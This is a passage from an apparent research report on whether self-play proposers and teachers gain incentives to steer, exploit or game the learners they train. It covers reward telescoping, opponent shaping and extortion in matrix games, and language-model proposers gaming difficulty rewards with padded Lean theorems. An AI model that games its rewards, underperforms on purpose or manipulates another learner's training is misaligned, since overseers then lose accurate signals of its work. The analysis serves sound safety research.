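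*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for a teacher that picks subtasks for a student network. It treats the student's parameters and optimizer state as a state that the teacher can't observe, and rewards the teacher with the change in the student's score. A footnote explains that these changes form a telescoping sum, so maximizing the teacher's total reward amounts to maximizing the student's final scores. Narvekar and Stone rely on a related fact when they add a bonus to a student's own reward. A bonus that is a difference between the "potentials" of successive situations leaves the best policy unchanged.

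Discounting might seem to spoil the cancellation, since a gain and a later loss no longer have equal weight. It doesn't make forgetting profitable, though, as a short derivation (original here) shows. Collecting the terms for each score, the discounted total is

−p₀ + (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + … + γ^{T−2}p_{T−1}) + γ^{T−1}p_T

For γ between 0 and 1, the weights on p₁ to p_T are all positive and sum to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the solver's later scores minus its starting score. A dip at any point therefore lowers the total. If accuracy falls by d and recovers in the next round, the proposer loses d and gets back only γd. With γ = 0.9, the sequence 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 earns 0.2 − 0.18 + 0.162 = 0.182, whereas rising to 0.6 and staying there earns 0.2. A temporary drop can still raise the total if it leads to higher scores later, but then the solver benefits too.

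The result depends on charging the proposer for losses. Some designers might prefer to clip negative rewards to zero, or to reward any change by its absolute size. For the same sequence of scores, without discounting:

| Reward | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clipped at zero | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Absolute change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

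Under both altered rewards, the proposer keeps getting reward for as long as the cycle continues, but the two differ in how far ahead it has to look (again an original observation). With absolute changes, the proposer gets 0.2 as soon as it makes the solver forget, so even one-round training reinforces this. With clipping, it gets nothing for the forgetting itself, which becomes attractive only through credit from the following round. A clipped reward is therefore safer with a myopic proposer than with a far-sighted one.

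SEAL uses a clipped reward, in which a self-edit earns 1 if it improves the model's performance and 0 otherwise. But SEAL discards each trial update after scoring it, so later self-edits can't earn rewards by repairing the damage from a harmful one. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

Matiisen and colleagues use an absolute value to choose tasks but leave the reward signed, unlike the third row of the table. For each task, their teacher keeps a running average Q of the score changes, and it favours tasks where |Q| is large. A task on which the student is getting worse has a large negative Q, so the teacher returns to it. The teacher is a selection rule, not a policy trained to maximize the sum of absolute changes, so it does not plan to cause forgetting. In experiments where a small network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, using the absolute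 value improved almost every version of the method.

Choosing tasks by absolute progress has a drawback, which *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes. Once a student has nearly mastered an easy task, its score still fluctuates, so its absolute progress there is never quite zero. On a harder task that the student hasn't begun to learn, progress is exactly zero. The teacher therefore keeps assigning the task the student already knows, which wastes training even when the teacher isn't trying to steer the student.

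The simpler of the two reward schemes that Matiisen and colleagues propose has a subtler gap, which they don't discuss. It scores only the task the student has just practised, and the reward is the change in score since the student last practised that task. Suppose the teacher raises task 1 from 0 to 0.9, then raises task 2 from 0 to 0.9 while the student's score on task 1 slips to 0.3. The teacher's rewards total 1.8, but the student's final scores add up to only 1.2. Going back to task 1 could even give a negative reward at first. If one practice session lifted the score from 0.3 to 0.7, the reward would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Their second scheme tests every task after each step, so it subtracts the slip when it happens and gives the correct total of 1.2.

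Gradient-alignment rewards fail to telescope for another reason. If the proposer's reward at each step were the actual fall in the reference loss, the rewards would add up to the total fall. The inner product approximates this for small steps, but *CompassPlay* uses the cosine, which ignores the size of the step. An original example with one parameter shows how a far-sighted proposer could exploit this. The reference loss is θ²/2 and the solver starts at θ = 1. One task would move θ straight to its optimum, 0, and another would move it only 0.1 towards 0. With one parameter, the cosine is 1 whenever the two gradients have the same sign, so both tasks earn 1 now. After the large step, the reference gradient is zero and no task can align with it. Ten small steps also bring θ to 0, but they earn 1 each. The proposer therefore earns 10 in total for teaching slowly and 1 for teaching fast, whereas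 a reward equal to the loss reduction would total 0.5 either way.

Real solvers have billions of parameters, and their gradients don't shrink to zero so neatly. But for them too, the total fall in the loss has a limit, while the sum of the cosines is limited only by the length of the run.

### Rollback and repeated payment

Telescoping also requires each round to start where the previous one ended. SOAR's rollback breaks this condition, so the teacher can be rewarded repeatedly for the same improvement until the three-step average reward passes 0.01 and triggers a promotion.

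Suppose every dataset the teacher writes raises the student's accuracy by 0.009. (This calculation is original to this report.) The average gain never reaches the threshold for promotion, so no promotion happens and the student ends the run exactly as it began. Yet the rewards add up to 1.8 over 200 steps. A student that kept its gains could never yield that much, because accuracy can't rise by more than 1.

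A teacher that added up its rewards over the whole run would have a reason to avoid promotion by keeping its average reward just under the threshold. Sundaram and colleagues plot one run on HARP, a collection of competition mathematics problems, in which the teacher's reward climbed from step 18 to step 27 and triggered a promotion. The reward then fell, because the improved student had set a higher baseline, and didn't begin its next sustained climb until around step 80. The teacher can't monitor the average because its prompt never changes, but it wouldn't need to if it had a fixed habit of writing mildly useful problems.

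SOAR's actual update doesn't reinforce that habit, because the leave-one-out baseline cancels any reward that all four datasets of a step share. If all four earn 0.009, every adjusted score is zero and the teacher learns nothing from the step. Now suppose one dataset earns 0.031 while the others still earn 0.009:

- The better dataset has a baseline of 0.009 and an adjusted score of 0.022.
- Each of the others has a baseline of about 0.016 and an adjusted score of about −0.007.

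The update makes the better dataset's problems more likely. The step's average reward is 0.0145, and if the two previous steps averaged 0.009, the three-step average is now about 0.0108, which is enough for a promotion. The teacher is fully rewarded for the large gain, and the smaller gains in later steps don't reduce that reward.

If the student were always rolled back to θ₀ and never promoted, a far-sighted teacher would gain nothing by holding back. Each reward would depend only on the current dataset, so the best plan for 200 steps would be to write the best dataset 200 times. This would be true even if the total reward were far above 1. Repeated rewards give the teacher a motive to hold back only when a large gain changes the student permanently and a small one doesn't.

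### One set of weights in two roles

When one model is both proposer and solver, it could raise the proposer's reward by solving badly. The objective that Zhao and colleagues write down for *Absolute Zero* makes this possible on paper. It adds the proposer's reward to λ times the solver's, where λ is a non-negative constant that they leave open. Filling in AZR's rewards for a task that the solver sometimes gets right gives

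(1 − s) + λs = 1 − (1 − λ)s

If λ is below 1, a task's contribution to the total reward falls as the solver improves. With λ = 0.5, a task with a solve rate of 0.25 contributes 0.875 and one with a solve rate of 0.75 contributes 0.625. Zhao and colleagues don't remark on this, and the algebra here is original. Because the reward is zero when all eight attempts fail, the best solver under λ = 0.5 would succeed about a third of the time. The implementation also gives wrong but well-formatted answers −0.5, which makes success worth more to the solver and lowers the critical value of λ from 1 to two thirds.

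Write ∇s for the direction that makes the solver more successful on a task x. Averaged over the tasks the proposer writes, the exact gradient of this objective is

[(1 − s) + λs] × ∇log π(x) + (λ − 1) × ∇s

The first part changes which tasks the model writes, and the second changes how well it solves them. When λ is below 1, the second part points towards solving them worse.

AZR's training instead follows the usual convention of treating rewards as constants, and it gives proposals and answers separate rewards. Leaving aside baselines and scaling, the two contributions are

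(1 − s) × ∇log π(x) from the proposals, and ∇s from the answers.

The term −∇s, which would have rewarded the model for failing at its own tasks, is gone. A correct answer is compared with other answers to the same type of task, scores above their average and becomes more likely, regardless of its effect on the proposer's reward. The proposer also gets no credit for λs, the solver's success on its task, which would have weakened its preference for hard tasks. Even λ has no effect, because after subtracting its baselines, AZR divides by the standard deviation for each role and task type, which cancels any constant multiplying all of the solver's rewards.

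Zweiger and colleagues follow the same convention for a practical reason, which is that SEAL's reward has no usable derivative.

Separate updates remove the systematic push towards failure, but the two roles still affect each other. Training on proposals moves weights that the solver also uses, and might make the solver better or worse by accident. An implementation could easily restore the push by mistake if it treated a proposal and its answers as one long episode and credited every token with the summed reward, because it would then train the answers on (1 − s) + λs.

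### How much an optimizer can extract from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a simpler, game-theoretic version of the question in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, where two players repeat the same game for T rounds. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which over a long game does almost as well as the best single action would have done against the same opponent. The other player, the optimizer, knows this and plans ahead.

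Deng and colleagues compare the optimizer's payoff with the Stackelberg value V, the most it could get in a single round by announcing a strategy, possibly a random mixture, and letting the learner respond as well as it can. They prove that, under a mild condition on the game, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner. Roughly, it repeats the strategy it would have announced until the learner settles on the best response.

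Whether it can get more depends on the game and on the learner. It can't get noticeably more than V per round in any of these cases:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has "no swap regret", a stronger guarantee. Looking back at all the rounds in which it played one particular action, it couldn't have done much better by playing some other action in those rounds.

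Many standard algorithms lack the third guarantee. They are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues give a game in which an optimizer can exploit such a learner. The optimizer picks a row and the learner a column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first. Here ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
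|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer gets 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer gets −2.

Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can do better by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, the optimizer earns about nothing, and Middle's total falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total soon drops below zero. Middle is now the learner's best action in every round, but its total takes all 500 rounds to return to zero. Right's total has stayed at zero throughout, so the learner plays Right, and the optimizer earns about 2 per round, for a total close to 1,000.

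The first half of that plan is pure steering, since its only purpose is to put the learner into a state that raises the optimizer's payoff later. An optimizer that considered only the current round would have no reason to play Top in preparation for the second half. Deng and colleagues describe the general problem as finding the best path through the learner's possible states. Each state is the list of total payoffs the learner's actions would have earned so far, and the optimizer's moves change it. They leave open how to compute the best path.

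The constant-sum case bears on difficulty rewards, though the connection is this report's own and is loose. For tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, the proposer's 1 − s and the solver's s add up to 1. If the theorem applied, clever sequences of tasks would gain the proposer nothing in the long run beyond what it could get by committing to one strategy. But writing only family B is such a commitment, so the theorem would not rule it out. With signed progress, the interests of the proposer and solver nearly coincide. If their payoffs were identical, V would already be the highest payoff in the game, and the proposer could gain nothing more. The room for elaborate manipulation lies between these extremes, where interests partly conflict, as they do under clipped gains or SOAR's promotion threshold.

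Unlike these learners, a language-model solver has no proven regret guarantee. It also acquires abilities, which changes the payoffs themselves, whereas the learner in a repeated game only revises its view of which action has the highest payoff. The theorems show that planning against a learner can yield large gains, but they don't estimate how large the gains would be in self-play.

A proposer may not find a profitable plan even if one exists. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that most of this work assumes the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs, which in practice it often doesn't. Steering can also be harder with more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) constructs a game with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than the Stackelberg value. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) studies how many rounds an optimizer needs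 to discover its Stackelberg strategy by playing. In one example with M actions, that number grows polynomially with M against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against some mean-based learners. Mean-based learners are also the ones from which a fully informed optimizer can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value.

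## Experiments with small learners whose horizon spans later updates

A proposer in training, unlike the optimizer in Deng and colleagues' game, would have to find a profitable plan by trial and error, and its updates would then have to reinforce that plan. Researchers have used very small games to study when this happens.

### A game against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues built two such tests. In the first, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. It repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and the one just before.

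| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that cooperates every time averages 0 per step, and one that defects every time averages −0.5. With a discount factor γ above 0.5, cooperating gives the higher discounted return. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though this gives it more reward, because the designers wanted a myopic agent.

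Carlsmith's example, in which an agent chooses each day between one point now and ten points for tomorrow's agent, has the same structure. Here the agent can't see its last move, and its policy is a single number that sets its chance of defecting.

The second test uses ordinary prediction. At each step, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss on that step. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Raising the second prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the current step's expected loss, but lowers the next step's by the variance of the first number. It therefore lowers the total expected loss whenever that variance is above 0.25.

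Plain learners almost always passed both tests. A policy gradient with γ = 0 learned to defect, and gradient descent on the current loss learned to predict zero.

Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step alone, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates stayed myopic, but many populations now cooperated in the first test and made the worse prediction in the second. These failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give selection more chances to spread that learner.

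### Two ways to reveal the incentive

An outer loop that compares learners over several steps can favor cooperation because it earns more reward over those steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared with T = 1, when selection compares the learners on a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second mechanism and tested the two separately.

To isolate the effect of the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with a second policy gradient, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps. The learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

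The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that policy has created. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is usually in the better row of the table. A steady cooperator earns 0 on each step and a steady defector earns −0.5. Selection therefore favors the cooperator, even though switching to defection would immediately earn it 0.5 more.

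Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because its environment still reflects the cooperative move of the learner it replaced, while the original defector earns −0.5. If their example is continued for one more step, both defectors earn −0.5, the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

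Q-learning shows the correlation without any outer loop. In this experiment, it chose at random a tenth of the time and otherwise picked the action with the higher running average of rewards. Even with γ = 0, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs.

The reward table suggests how this happens. During a long stretch of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, so the agent's average reward for defecting rises until the agent switches to it. The first defection after the switch also earns 0.5, but the next ones earn −0.5, and the average soon falls below the one for cooperating. The two averages stay close, and neither reflects the fact that defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately than cooperating.

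The Q-learning result is weaker than 3 in 5 suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, only 10 failed. All 30 runs began with an artificial memory of the agent having defected twice in a row, and with the environment set as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that special start, the agent always learned to defect. Agents that did learn to cooperate kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps.

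For a proposer, the correlation matters if training compares tasks that faced different solvers, which a leave-one-out baseline within a round avoids.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates loses the 0.5, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before selection.

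In the five-learner example, rotation moves the defector from its bad state to an environment where another learner has just cooperated, so the defector earns 0.5 again. A cooperator that moves into the environment the defector left earns −1, the lowest possible reward. Selection then replaces that cooperator with a copy of a defector, so defection now spreads.

Context swapping returned the results of both tests to nearly those of plain learners, except in small populations with very short intervals. With 10 learners and selection after every step, cooperation still made up as much as 20% of moves. All the Q-learning runs passed once the agents rotated.

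The remedy failed in a simulation of the news recommender that used ten kinds of article. In the simulation, showing a type of user one kind of article increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders with selection every 10 steps. Selection made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, selection produced larger changes only for recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level it produced smaller changes, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

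Rotating the recommenders had no noticeable effect on these changes when selection was running, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the user populations start out identical but diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Solvers that train on different tasks also diverge.

### Looking one update ahead

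The environment in the first test stores only one move, whereas a solver's parameters reflect everything it has trained on. The experiments closest to the solver's case come from opponent shaping, in which researchers train one agent to influence how another learns. The other agent is often a "naive learner", which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The naive learner roughly corresponds to the solver, and the shaping agent to a far-sighted proposer.

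Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its reward as it will be after the partner's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

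Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters and η is the partner's step size. For small steps, this adds one term to the naive gradient:

η × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ × ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first gradient measures how the agent's reward depends on the partner's parameters, and the second part measures how the agent can change the direction of the partner's learning. For a proposer, the corresponding term would credit it for making the solver's next update increase the proposer's reward.

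Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that two separate players repeat over many moves. Each gets −1 per move if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per move, close to the −2 of permanent mutual defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. About 81% of the time they had learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

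Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, though the LOLA agent, which looked ahead, gained more. These results used exact gradients and full access to the partner's parameters. When two LOLA agents estimated their gradients from sampled games instead of computing them exactly, their average fell somewhat, to −1.17.

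### Horizons of many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon from one update to 100. Its method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as one step in a larger game. After each step, the partner makes its ordinary update and the M-FOS network chooses its policy for the next game. Training rewards the network for the total over all 100 games, so it can get less reward in early games if that changes the partner in a way that brings more reward later.

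With the same payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner had become cooperative. It then alternated between plain defection and something close to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating the partner's best response but keeps most of the gains for the extortioner. The partner kept taking gradient steps towards a good response, but M-FOS changed its policy before the partner reached one.

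Agents with the same long horizon can still learn different policies. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimizers and reported the better result for each pairing. Against LOLA, a genetic algorithm found a policy that scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, while PPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, reached near-perfect cooperation, at −1.03 to −1.02. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the longer horizon may have revealed the incentive to exploit LOLA in both cases, but only the genetic algorithm found a policy that did so.

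Two copies of M-FOS also learned to cooperate, averaging −1.01, when Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS with naive learners and then gradually replaced those learners with copies of M-FOS.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why that training schedule works. They also put many partner updates inside one training episode, but with a single network that remembers earlier games and can adapt to what it has seen. In their experiments:

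- Against naive learners, this agent learned extortion, even if it started out always defecting.
- When two agents that had already learned extortion met, each one's pressure on the other pushed both towards cooperation.
- A mixed group of naive and far-sighted agents learned to cooperate, but a group of far-sighted agents alone stayed in mutual defection.

The last result may seem odd. The far-sighted agents update only after a whole series of games, so within a series they never see each other learn and get no evidence that their actions can change a partner.

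Meulemans and colleagues also found that counting later rewards helps only if they are credited to the right actions. Suppose a naive partner plays eight games in parallel and then makes one update from all of them. A move in one game influences that update only slightly, but the changed partner then plays in all eight. If the training code credits the move only with later rewards from its own game, it misses seven eighths of the later effect. Their method, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with rewards from every parallel game after the update. Versions without this correction had an equally long horizon but defected from the start. A self-play solver also trains on batches, so a single task's effect on later rewards could be diluted in a similar way.

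In a harder game, two agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The far-sighted agent got its naive partner to do more of the cleaning. The partner still earned more than it did against agents trained with the other methods, because there were more apples to harvest.

A November 2026 method does without most of the information that earlier shapers needed. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule, which updates the agent's policy after each match using the agent's own experience. The network has no access to the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. It is trained to maximize the agent's average reward over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, with partner updates in between.

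The method, DUOS, uses a leave-one-out baseline that compares whole lifetimes. The code runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies and scores each policy change by the rewards that follow it in that lifetime, minus the average over the same period in the other three. If an early change leads to higher rewards from the partner in only one lifetime, the difference remains in the score, whereas a baseline within a single round would cancel it.

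In tests of 50 matches against a naive learner, both players at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. To test whether this came from how the DUOS agent's policy had changed over time, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with the agent using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The final policy was met with high cooperation only when the earlier policies had come first, which is unusually direct evidence that the agent steered the naive learner.

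DUOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves in 93.4% of rounds. This is less surprising given that Lee and colleagues rewarded both players in those training games with the average of their two scores.

They found no shaping in Coin Game, where two agents move around a small grid collecting coins. The learned rule could only scale ordinary policy-gradient updates there, and it left them almost unchanged. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* succeeded in this game with a more flexible design. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another method, which works on the partner's beliefs. It improved behaviour in controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the quality of its value estimates and the scale of its gradients.

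### Language-model agents

Language models can learn to do this too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters. Each move was a single token, such as C or D. In the baseline, both models saw the last pair of moves and updated after every 20-round game. In the shaping experiment, one model, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five games, to increase its total reward over all five. Its partner still updated after each game. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome in the trial.

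The table compares prisoner's dilemma results for this method, ShapeLLM, and the two earlier methods. Mutual defection scores −2 in the first two rows and 1 in the third, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Partner updates within the horizon | Two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 1 | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS | 100 | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
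| ShapeLLM | 5 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The ShapeLLM partner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but it had learned to cooperate almost all the time with a shaper that almost never did. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

The shaper differed from the baseline models in both its horizon and the information it received. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore ran a control in which one baseline model received a summary of the moves so far in the current game. The summary alone did not produce shaping. This control is imperfect because the shaper's summary also covered earlier games, but it makes the longer horizon the more likely cause of the shaping.

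Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Two naive models averaged 1.30 each, mostly because they both settled on hares. When a shaper replaced one of them, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper had the same kind of training as in the prisoner's dilemma, but under these payoffs it had no reason to exploit its partner.

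In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce cooperation. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning on three games, one of which involved free-text negotiation. The models became greedy in all three. LOLA was impractical as a remedy because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters.

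They used Advantage Alignment instead, which doesn't simulate the partner's updates at all. It assumes that the partner tends to choose actions that are valuable to it, and it changes the credit for each of the agent's own actions. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Leaving out constants, the credit becomes

the agent's advantage + the partner's advantage × the agent's recent advantages

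The second term reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well lately, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly. The trained models cooperated but punished greed. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a naive agent against it, the naive agent learned to cooperate and could not exploit the frozen model. The credit formula accounted for the partner's learning, but the sum of rewards still covered only one game. Training required access to the partner's rewards, although the finished model did not.

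### Shaping without a special method

Researchers designed all of these methods to shape a partner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents LOLA and M-FOS as examples of AI spontaneously rediscovering strategies from game theory. That description is fair to the extent that nobody programmed in tit-for-tat or extortion, but the researchers did create the incentive to find such strategies by making the training objective depend on how the partner learns.

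In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the special objective and trained agents with standard reinforcement learning on 100-move prisoner's dilemma games. Each agent played half its games against other learning agents and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work it out from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

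This ability made them exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two such extortioners then pushed each other towards cooperation, as in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues. Agents in the full mixture also learned to cooperate, but they fell back into mutual defection if they trained only against one another or were told at the start who their partner was.

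So an agent can learn to shape its partner without a method designed for that purpose. Its horizon still had to cover the partner's adaptation, but a 100-move game was long enough because the partner adapted within the game, without needing to change its parameters. A one-round proposer can't shape a solver this way if the solver changes only through training. A tutor like the one in Sherpa is closer to the 100-move game, since its student adapts during the conversation that determines the reward.

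### From matrix games to proposers

The training horizon can change what an agent learns even when the payoffs stay the same, and this is the result most likely to carry over to proposers. In the same prisoner's dilemma, naive learners defected while agents with longer horizons learned extortion or tit-for-tat. Krueger and colleagues also found in their tests that the longer horizon can come from selection around a myopic learner, which matters for self-play systems that select among models.

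The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. A player in a matrix game directly controls its partner's reward, so it can reward cooperation at one time and punish it at another. A proposer whose tasks go through a reliable checker can only choose what the solver practises, because the solver gets reward for correct answers whatever the proposer would prefer. That limit disappears in SOAR, where nobody checks the teacher's answers, and the teacher has even more control over its student's learning than a player in the prisoner's dilemma has over its partner's.

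The partners also learn different things. M-FOS could push a naive learner back and forth because the learner's policy was just five probabilities, which a few gradient steps could reverse. A solver acquires skills, and a proposer can't count on removing a skill and restoring it a few rounds later. Holding back useful tasks, as in the two-family example, would be easier because the solver only has to stay as it is.

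Most shaping agents learned to steer their partners by practising on a great many of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a version of DUOS trained only against copies of itself used 256,000 lifetimes, and a comparable version of M-FOS used about 2.8 million. If each lifetime took as much compute as one SOAR run, which is at least 1,500 GPU-hours, 256,000 lifetimes would take at least 384 million GPU-hours. A plan that spans a whole self-play run is therefore very unlikely to emerge from this kind of training.

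Extending a proposer's credit over a few persistent solver updates would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Garcia Segura and colleagues needed only 200 to 300 training epochs on a single GPU with five partner updates in the horizon, and SOAR already trains each trial student for ten updates before it calculates a reward. However, the proposer would have to find its plan among all the problems it could write, whereas the Gemma models had only two legal moves.

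## Proposers that game their rewards in language-model self-play

Language-model proposers learn to raise their rewards in ways their designers didn't want. Researchers have found them padding theorems with irrelevant alternatives, writing one kind of question over and over, and renaming problems they had just read. These behaviours count as gaming because they raise the proposer's reward without the solver learning what the designers care about. Gaming alone isn't evidence of steering, because ordinary one-round training is enough to explain a behaviour that raises the proposer's reward in the round where it appears.

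### Theorems padded with alternatives

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies, with about 200 rounds on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems stated in Lean. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts three roles from one prover with 7 billion parameters. For each target theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each theorem, old or new. A third model, the Guide, scores every new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer earns

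difficulty reward × Guide score

The difficulty reward is 1 − s, but it is zero for theorems the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide is not trained.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score from the reward, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions join many clauses with "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have a conclusion of this kind, but over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually did, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more usable training problems than in the full system, but it proved fewer of the targets.

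The damage was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once and estimated that the share would level off at 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. When they refitted the main run's curve on random halves of its data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the other estimate is about as noisy, the 1.6-point gap is only about one standard deviation of the difference. The better evidence for the Guide is that the full system was ahead at every point in training.

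The low rate of "or" conclusions under the Guide is less informative, because the researchers largely designed the Guide to produce it. They wrote its instructions after looking through a long test run for flawed problems, and the final rubric gives zero to a conclusion with several unrelated alternatives.

Bailey and colleagues don't say why using "or" would increase the proposer's reward, but there is a plausible reason. To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one clause, but it first has to find one that it can prove. Such a theorem is provable but easy to fail at, so a difficulty reward favors it. The proposer receives that reward immediately, so this is gaming within a round. The drift became severe only about 4 million model outputs into the run, but that doesn't suggest planning, since training can take a long time to find and reinforce a pattern.

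It would be useful to know whether the solver got better at padded theorems with practice, but that measurement is missing. If the solver still solved them only about half the time after thousands of examples, they would be a real case of the unteachable family B from the earlier example. However, one-round training also drifts towards such tasks.

Other theorem provers have had similar trouble. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) note that STP needs filters to remove inelegant conjectures, and that Minimo's proposer produced longer conjectures instead of deeper ones. They model theorems as a network, linking pairs that every prover finds about equally hard, and study a proposer that has no reward and moves at random between linked theorems. Under their assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially, but many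 of these may be closely related and unimportant, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. The reward may therefore not be to blame for every dull theorem. In SGS, though, the padding built up as the proposer trained on its difficulty reward, so the reward is the likelier cause there.

Two further experiments with SGS suggest that gaming was less harmful than some other problems with the proposer. In one, Bailey and colleagues froze the proposer, so it could not learn to game its reward. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems it wrote, useful new ones became scarcer, and the run ended up behind the one with the padded theorems. In the other, they removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer an unproved target. The proposer still wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than it did by practising on the targets alone. Showing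 the proposer a relevant target therefore seems to have mattered more than the Guide did.

### When the solver becomes too consistent

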